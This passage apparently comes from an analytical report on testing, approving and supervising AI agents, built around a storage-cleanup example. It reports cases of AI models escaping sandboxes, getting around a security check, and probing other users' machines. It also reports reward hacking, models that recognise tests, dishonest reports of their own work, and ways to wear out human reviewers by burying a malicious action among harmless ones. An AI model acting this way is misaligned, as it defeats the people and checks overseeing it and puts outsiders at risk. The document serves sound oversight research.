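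The formulas also assume the test runs are a random sample of real ones. Testers usually write scenarios by hand or pick ones likely to cause trouble, which helps them find failures but gives a poor estimate of how common those failures are. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more representative sample at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after the new model's release.

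Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. Where Williams and colleagues could compare it with prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task). It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

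Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The main predictions were for chat and excluded Codex. Agents use tools much more heavily than chat does, so a poor simulation would probably distort their results more. The company could adapt the method by collecting real instructions from its engineers and running the storage agent on them in a copy of the storage.

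### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A clean test contains more information than the 3/n bound uses. Some queries come closer to causing a failure than others, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures that their tests are too small to show. For each test query, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They can measure it by sampling many responses or, for some behaviours, by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

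They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory (the mathematics of unusually large observations) predicts that the scores at the top follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

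For example, suppose the company tests 1,000 instructions and finds that the top 1% each have at least a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and the top 0.1% at least a 1% chance. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, for a tenfold increase in the number of instructions. If the line continues, −ln p falls to 3.1 for the worst of 10,000 instructions and to 2.0 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 5% and 13%. A few instructions would then cause much of the risk, and the company could look for what they have in common.

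To find the chance of at least one failure across all n queries, Jones and colleagues combine the elicitation probabilities:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

This is the per-step formula without the assumption that every chance is equal. It can give a high total risk even when no single query is very dangerous.

They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error was still about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been wrong by much more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

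The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries and depended on real queries resembling the test queries. Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but only with multiple-choice questions. Applying the method to agents would take a lot of computation, because measuring a failure probability of 0.1% takes thousands of complete runs for each instruction. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling less from queries that look safe, since only the highest scores affect the forecast.

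Other methods find rare failures with fewer samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling, in which the tester samples from an altered model that fails more often. Each failure then counts in proportion to

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model.

If the altered model produces a particular failure 1,000 times as often as the original, each instance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate becomes unreliable if the altered model seldom produces some kind of failure that the original is prone to. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead. They use signals inside the model to identify unfinished responses that look likely to end in failure, and regularly move effort towards them. A company that uses another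 company's model over the internet usually can't see those signals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that such direct estimates could be used as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety benchmarks describe a situation to the model and ask how it would act, which is much easier than testing its behaviour as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents. A questionnaire gives the model a short description that states the relevant facts, and often a few answers to choose from. An agent has to find those facts in emails, files and chat messages, and can combine its tools in ways no questionnaire lists. It also responds to the results of its own actions, and its harness can add memory and planning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their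 evidence is preliminary and that it is an open question whether a model's answers match its behaviour as an agent.

Alt measured the difference directly. Each of the eleven SayDo tasks pairs an innocent instruction with a hidden hazard. In one, the robot has to put everything that needs cooling into a fridge meant for reagents, and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. If the model refuses, a simulated operator urges it to comply up to three times. Alt tested six models on each task in six forms, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The rate of unsafe actions was 14% in chat and 47% with the arm, an increase of 33 percentage points (95% interval 22 to 43).

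Three open-weight models account for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%, although in chat it had looked as safe as the GPT models. The three closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, showed no measurable increase. Their chat answers were therefore a fair guide to their average behaviour in these tasks, but Alt could know this only after running both tests. In 73% of unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting, so ignorance of the hazard does not explain most of the failures.

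Tests with software tools show a similar gap between words and actions. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), six models produced 219 cases in which they refused in text but still made the unsafe tool call, even when their instructions stressed safety. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), 8.57% of the 16,822 cases with a substantive tool call combined a harmful action with a written refusal or objection. The rate varied greatly between models and reached 50% for Llama-4-Scout.

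A model's promise to comply does not reliably predict whether it will. The three models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave a strong commitment to comply in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the models made this commitment every time, an assessor could not have used it to predict which runs would fail.

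### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test because it expects someone to check, or worse because it expects no real consequences. Either would make the measured rate misleading.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. The paper treats these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that fails to spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it without being asked. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when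 they recognise a test.

Souly and colleagues counted how often models raised the possibility that they were being tested without being asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. These figures may understate how often the models recognised a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

Either the environment or the task can reveal that an agent is being tested. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks in their improved simulation, the models could barely distinguish the results from real work. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opportunities to sabotage safety research still looked like tests, however realistic the tools were. Souly and colleagues note that this matters less if the agent will meet the same tasks in real use, because it would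 be equally suspicious there. Freeing storage space is an ordinary task, so the company can concentrate on making the environment realistic.

There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising tests changed a model's safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Testers can reduce the problem by using real material. When Williams and colleagues did this, models suspected a test about as often in simulated conversations as in real use. Alt found that models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, and so put one or two harmless tasks before it.

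### Short tests and long runs

Most of these tests are much shorter than the work agents do. AURA-Eval scores a single decision, and Williams and colleagues mainly score a single reply. SayDo allows 15 to 40 calls, but one turn of Codex can contain hundreds. A short test cannot show an early mistake leading to later ones, or a series of harmless-looking steps that adds up to something harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite attacks that work by escalating gradually over a long conversation.

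The measurements so far don't show how much length matters. In SayDo, models acted unsafely in 21% of runs that needed one answer and 43% of runs in which they acted step by step. But the longer runs also had a different format and gave the models feedback after each action, so length may not be the cause. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of a conversation instead of one, although results from chat may not apply well to agents.

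The company could test the effect of length separately by placing the misleading "old" folder where the storage agent finds it after about 10 steps in some runs and about 500 in others. If the agent removes the contracts more often in the longer runs, the company should either limit real runs to a length it has tested or base its estimate on the longer test runs.

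## Deciding whether to deploy on incomplete evidence

To decide whether to deploy the storage agent, the company has to consider both what the agent's permissions allow and how often it made mistakes in testing. The permissions rule out some losses without any testing. If the credential cannot turn off backups, for example, the company doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would try. For losses that the permissions still allow, the company needs to estimate how often the agent would cause them.

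Suppose the agent cannot read file contents and can only move files to the 30-day quarantine folder, from which a separate job later deletes them. The company then loses a needed file for good only if the agent moves it and nobody notices in time, so

expected losses per year = runs per year × P(agent moves a needed file) × P(nobody notices within 30 days).

The agent runs every night. It made no mistakes on 100 test tasks, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. If staff overlook 5% of its mistakes, the company could expect up to 365 × 0.03 × 0.05 ≈ 0.55 losses a year, or roughly one every two years.

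### A safety case for the storage agent

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning so that other people can check it for mistakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each consists of a claim, the evidence for it, an argument connecting the two, and the assumptions the argument needs.

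The company might claim that this version of the agent, running nightly on its main file storage, will permanently lose a needed file less than once a year on average. The argument is that a permanent loss requires several things to go wrong together, and that the company has evidence about each of them. With invented test results, it might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
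|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot erase files itself | The credential's permissions, and a test deletion that failed | The agent can reach no other credential |
| The agent rarely moves a needed file | No mistakes on 100 test tasks | Real folders and instructions resemble the tested ones |
| Staff notice a missing file within 30 days | Staff reported 19 of 20 folders that the company hid in a drill | Staff open the files the agent moves as often as those in the drill |
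| The company can restore the file | A successful test restoration | The quarantine folder never runs out of space |

The weakest part of the case is the claim that staff will notice mistakes. The agent picks files that nobody has opened for a long time, so staff are least likely to notice when these are gone. A contract that someone consults once a year could easily spend 30 days in quarantine without anyone looking for it. If staff overlook half of the mistakes instead of 5%, the upper estimate rises to about 5.5 losses a year and the case fails. The company would then need 1,000 clean test tasks instead of 100 to bring the estimate back to 0.55. It would probably be easier to have each folder's owner confirm the final deletion, although the case would then depend on owners reading what they confirm.

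### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, often while it acts as an agent, so things can go wrong before deployment. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

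The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member then writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case.

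The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside customers.

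Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubted that following all of it would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that it relies on listing risks, which is also hard to do when an agent's action space is open-ended. He would count an attempt to break a restriction as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, and would give vetoes to board members and technical staff too.

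The written dissent is useful only if employees feel free to disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies shortly after OpenAI dismissed them from their safety jobs. They said the way the company handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme.

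### How much risk is acceptable

A safety case also needs a standard to meet, and the storage company set its own, "less than once a year". Some industries have agreed limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A common rule is to reduce risks between such limits as far as is reasonably practicable.

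Frontier AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which require particular safeguards once a model has a given capability. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability shows that harm is possible, but not how likely or severe it is in a given setting. The storage company would learn very little from a threshold, because almost any model that can use a shell can lose a contract. The probability of that loss depends on the credential, the folders and the people who check them.

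Developers also compare a system's risk with a baseline, such as human performance, a competitor's model or their own previous model. Such a comparison contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, writes that in internal tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission.

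A baseline that moves with each release can also hide growing risk. If a developer accepts each new model as long as it adds no more than 10% to the risk of the last, the tenth new model could be 2.6 times as risky as the original. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could rise this way without anyone detecting it.

They also find that methods for judging a system's total risk are underdeveloped. The same problem arises for a company with many agents. If it accepts 200 agents one by one, each expected to cause one serious loss every 50 years, it should expect four serious losses a year. Many developers also leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires to allow for errors in the assessment. With a tenfold margin, the storage company would need an estimate below 0.1 losses a year, and even the optimistic estimate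 of 0.55 would be too high.

### Deploying in stages

A company can approve a small deployment on evidence that would not justify a large one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and notes that deployments vary in type and degree. In a staged deployment, a small group uses the system first under close monitoring. The company decides beforehand what would make it pause, and widens access only if the results are good enough.

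The storage agent might begin with one team's finished projects, and an engineer would check every move the next morning. The company would pause the agent if it moved a needed file, tried to reach other folders or ran without a working log. After 100 clean runs, it could work on three more teams' folders. At one run a night, those 100 runs would take more than three months, and the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The early stages limit the damage and show how the agent behaves under real conditions, but they can't show that severe failures are rare.

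It helps to set the conditions for deployment before anyone has a reason to relax them. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a general form in which a model with a certain capability requires certain safeguards, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that leading developers' policies include conditions for halting when safeguards are insufficient.

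Someone still has to enforce the conditions when a release is due. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, reprinted from the *New York Times*, describes two employees who warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to keep the release on time. OpenAI said it takes security concerns seriously.

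In August 2026, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run so it could first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

Early stages may receive less formal scrutiny than later ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. Limiting the number of users also doesn't guarantee that harm will be limited, because one user's agent can affect people outside the company.

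### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a staged deployment that went wrong. The company had trained a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited group of employees access and monitored their use, and the model then behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

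Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox's limits, but this model often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to the company's Slack. The contest's rules asked for a submission on GitHub, and after about an hour the model got around the sandbox's restrictions and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

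On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model got around the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable by itself while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Evaluations designed for shorter runs also give a persistent model less time to find a way past a restriction.

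OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new adversarial evaluations. OpenAI says that improving the model's results on these also made it safer in real use, but gives no figures.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, because it had found that its models became worse at this as runs went on.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has examined it.
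- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the agent had done.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by running the model again in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks and began tuning them to interrupt users less.

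The replay is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch a serious failure. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the share of actions caught. Even if the safeguards had caught a serious attempt in each of 20 replays, the true rate of missed attempts could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI also notes that randomness and imperfect reconstruction may prevent a replay from reproducing the original misbehaviour, in which case it doesn't test whether the monitor would catch it. All the environments came from failures OpenAI already knew about, and the company graded the results itself.

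Its examples of low-severity cases also leave room for disagreement. In one, the model started a second coding agent with a setting that loosened its restrictions, which the job didn't require. In another, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to enter some belonging to other employees. In a third, its commands had stopped responding, so it tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Someone who rates severity by what that command could have done, rather than by the actual damage, might not call the case minor.

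### Learning from deployment

OpenAI concludes from this case that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers also need limited deployment, monitoring and the ability to pause. Its claim about evaluations is hard to dispute for an agent with an open-ended action space. For example, Williams and colleagues' forecasts for ChatGPT went wrong mostly where the simulated environment differed from the real one. A company that waited for tests to rule out every serious failure would never deploy a useful agent.

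The objection is that deployment can harm people who never agreed to take part. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued that iterative deployment, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

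Robinson wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that those industries learned their redundancy and planning from disasters that killed thousands. Their history supports Robinson's call for more safeguards, but it does not show that a new industry can work them all out in advance.

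Longer testing before deployment would not have protected everyone either, because outsiders need protection from tests as well as from deployments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, and the contest submission also came from an evaluation.

A separate objection is that developers fix only the failures they have seen. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing access to the long-running model and publishing the details. But he argues that OpenAI then restored access to a model that still tried to get round restrictions, with better safeguards to catch it. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the main cause. He suggests that if such attempts are frequent, it may be right to treat the training run as a failure and start again, though he concedes that this standard currently looks unreasonable. He also notes that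 people learned of the model's escapes mostly because it reported its finished work, so they might never learn of an escape it did not report.

Events since July partly support him. In September, another OpenAI model exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Singh reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October with more safeguards and no internet access for frontier training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, still found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

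Removing internet access is a broader fix than adding an evaluation for one kind of escape, because it also protects outsiders from behaviour nobody has seen yet, if the block holds. Learning from deployment is easiest to defend when permissions limit the worst possible failure at each stage to something the company can repair, and when the people at risk have agreed to take part. The storage agent's first stage comes close to meeting both conditions, since its mistakes mostly affect one team and the company can reverse them for 30 days. A deployment in which one escape can reach other organisations meets neither condition, however few people use it.

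### Approving a plan instead of the agent

Reid and colleagues suggest approving an agent's plan for each job, which avoids some of these difficulties. The company would only have to show that one proposed set of actions is acceptable, not that the storage agent behaves well in every possible run.

The agent would first run with permission to list files but not move them, and would produce a list of folders to quarantine. A person would strike out any that the company needs. Ordinary software could then move the remaining folders and nothing else, so the agent would never need permission to change anything. This turns an open-ended action space into a list that someone can read. The software should also check that nobody has changed the folders since the approval, because a folder that was unused on Monday may hold a new contract by Wednesday.

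Approving a plan works less well if the agent has to carry it out itself. An agent repairing a program, for example, often can't know its tenth step until it has seen the result of the ninth. The approved plan then has to be vague, or the agent has to come back for approval whenever it changes course. The agent may also not stick to a plan that looks harmless. In the contest, "post the results to Slack" would have been a good plan, but the model also posted them on GitHub. Approval limits what an agent does only if its permissions or the harness prevent it from doing anything else.

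The approver also has to be able to judge the plan. Reid and colleagues note that long-horizon planning has no established right answer to check a plan against, and that early errors compound over later steps. The storage agent's plan is much simpler, but it might list 400 folders, and the approver would have to recognise that the one named "old" contains this year's contracts.

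## Human approval and its limits

If an agent can't plan its whole job in advance, a person can approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, then waits for the user to allow or reject the action. This was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace the approval prompts with an automated check.

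An approval prompt appears before any harm occurs. It also goes to someone who may have information the agent lacks, such as the fact that the folder named "old" contains this year's contracts. But it helps only if that person reads it properly, and an agent can produce far more prompts than anyone can read.

### How many actions one person can check

Suppose an agent makes a tool call every five seconds and a reviewer spends thirty seconds on each one. In an hour,

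calls made = 3,600 ÷ 5 = 720,

calls reviewed = 3,600 ÷ 30 = 120.

If an agent makes a call every five seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, it would take six reviewers to keep up. With a single reviewer, the agent has to wait for each approval, so each call takes 35 seconds instead of five. A run of 1,000 calls then takes almost ten hours instead of an hour and a half, and the reviewer spends most of that time reading prompts. To keep up with the agent at full speed, a single reviewer would have to decide on each call in five seconds.

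Shorter jobs are easier to review. Anthropic found that each instruction from a Claude Code user sets off around ten actions on average, which would take five minutes to review at thirty seconds per action. Some instructions set off more than 100 actions, which would take at least 50 minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to check a command that lists a folder, but far too little for a 200-line script the agent has just written.

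In practice, reviewers speed up as approval requests pile up, and they scrutinize each request less. This decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue, and it can leave a company with a complete record of approvals that nobody thought about.

### What reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment so far on whether people approve dangerous agent commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

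The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the automated check that replaces the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only six that it had allowed. The full breakdown follows from these figures:

| Who stopped the dangerous command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
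| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Adding the testers' rejections to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers also missed more dangerous commands later in a session. They rejected about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the later group, and some of the fall would not be due to fatigue. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

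The 13.6% rate may not hold for all human review. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it while announcing that it would replace the prompts. The testers worked on an artificial codebase, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose company's files are at risk. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report the false-positive rates for the experiment, meaning the share of harmless actions that each side blocked. A program that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones, so a fair comparison needs these rates too.

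Some evidence from real use supports this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. But users chose between the two modes themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the gap.

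### What users approve in practice

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show whether they do, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed commands were harmless. Users' responses to a planted harmful command are better evidence because the right answer is known.

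When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time, so the same people do push back when asked what the agent should do overall. A user may reject a plan simply because it would build the wrong thing, so this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch.

Many actions run without a person approving them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts turned off. A company that relies on approval prompts should therefore check whether its staff still see them.

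### A model of the tired reviewer

Since attention runs out, it might be safer to ask for less of it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. In it, a guard (software that scores the risk of each action) either lets an action run or escalates it to a person. After ℓ escalations, the person's reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring, the slope is how much reliability each further review costs, and r_min is the lowest it can go. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

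A dangerous action is stopped only if the guard escalates it and the reviewer then catches it:

P(stopped) = P(guard escalates it) × r(ℓ).

Suppose the storage agent takes 100 actions and the last one is dangerous. If the guard escalates all 100, the reviewer is exhausted by the end and has a 20% chance of stopping the dangerous one. Suppose instead that the guard escalates only the 20 actions it rates as riskiest, with a 70% chance of including the dangerous one. If the reviewer is still fresh and always stops the dangerous action when it is escalated, the overall chance of stopping it is 70%, so escalating fewer actions is much safer in this example.

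Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that escalates 26%, the attack doesn't start to work until there are about 100 harmless actions. The second guard only delays the problem, since reviewers are equally tired under either guard by about 250 harmless actions.

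This is a model, not an experiment on people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from that assumption. The formula also has no term for rest, so the simulated reviewer never recovers after a break.

Its most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous actions early on and 5% later. If those rates applied, a guard that kept its reviewer fresh would beat one that escalated everything, as long as it escalated more than 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%, of the dangerous actions. Sending fewer prompts may therefore help, but the reviewer would still stop no more than 17% of the dangerous actions.

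A reviewer also needs to know what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The "cautious" reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 safe. Real reviewers may disagree more or less than this, but a company can reduce the disagreement by writing down what reviewers should reject.

### Why people defer to agents

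Fatigue is one of several reasons people approve things they shouldn't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on automation and applies it to agents. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own. People also become complacent when a system usually works, and after 200 harmless prompts they have little reason to read the next one closely.

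An agent's user also has to get the task done and review the agent's requests, and these two jobs conflict. The engineer who supervises the storage agent wants the space freed, and every rejection delays that. To judge a request properly, the engineer has to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what the command would change. The agent produces this information quickly and spreads it across its reasoning, tool calls and results.

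A trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) suggests that expertise doesn't prevent people from deferring to AI agents. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which was randomly assigned to favour a particular option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time at most. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts weren't necessarily making mistakes. But the result matters for oversight because a decision recorded as the analyst's may reflect the agent's preference.

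Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. An engineer who hasn't cleaned up the storage by hand for a year may no longer remember which programs use which folders. Agents could also learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve, if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them.

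One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions as it goes. This difference is real but doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Much of their evidence comes from older automation, chatbots and developers' own accounts, so it is better at explaining why oversight of agents could weaken than at showing how much it has.

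### How experienced users supervise

Users seem to change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

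Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

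This is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the interruptions prevented harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, so experience may not have caused all of the change.

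Someone has to be watching an agent to interrupt it, and watching becomes harder as agents work for longer. The typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. At one call every five seconds, a 45-minute turn contains 540 calls. Tool calls were also less likely to have some form of human involvement on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

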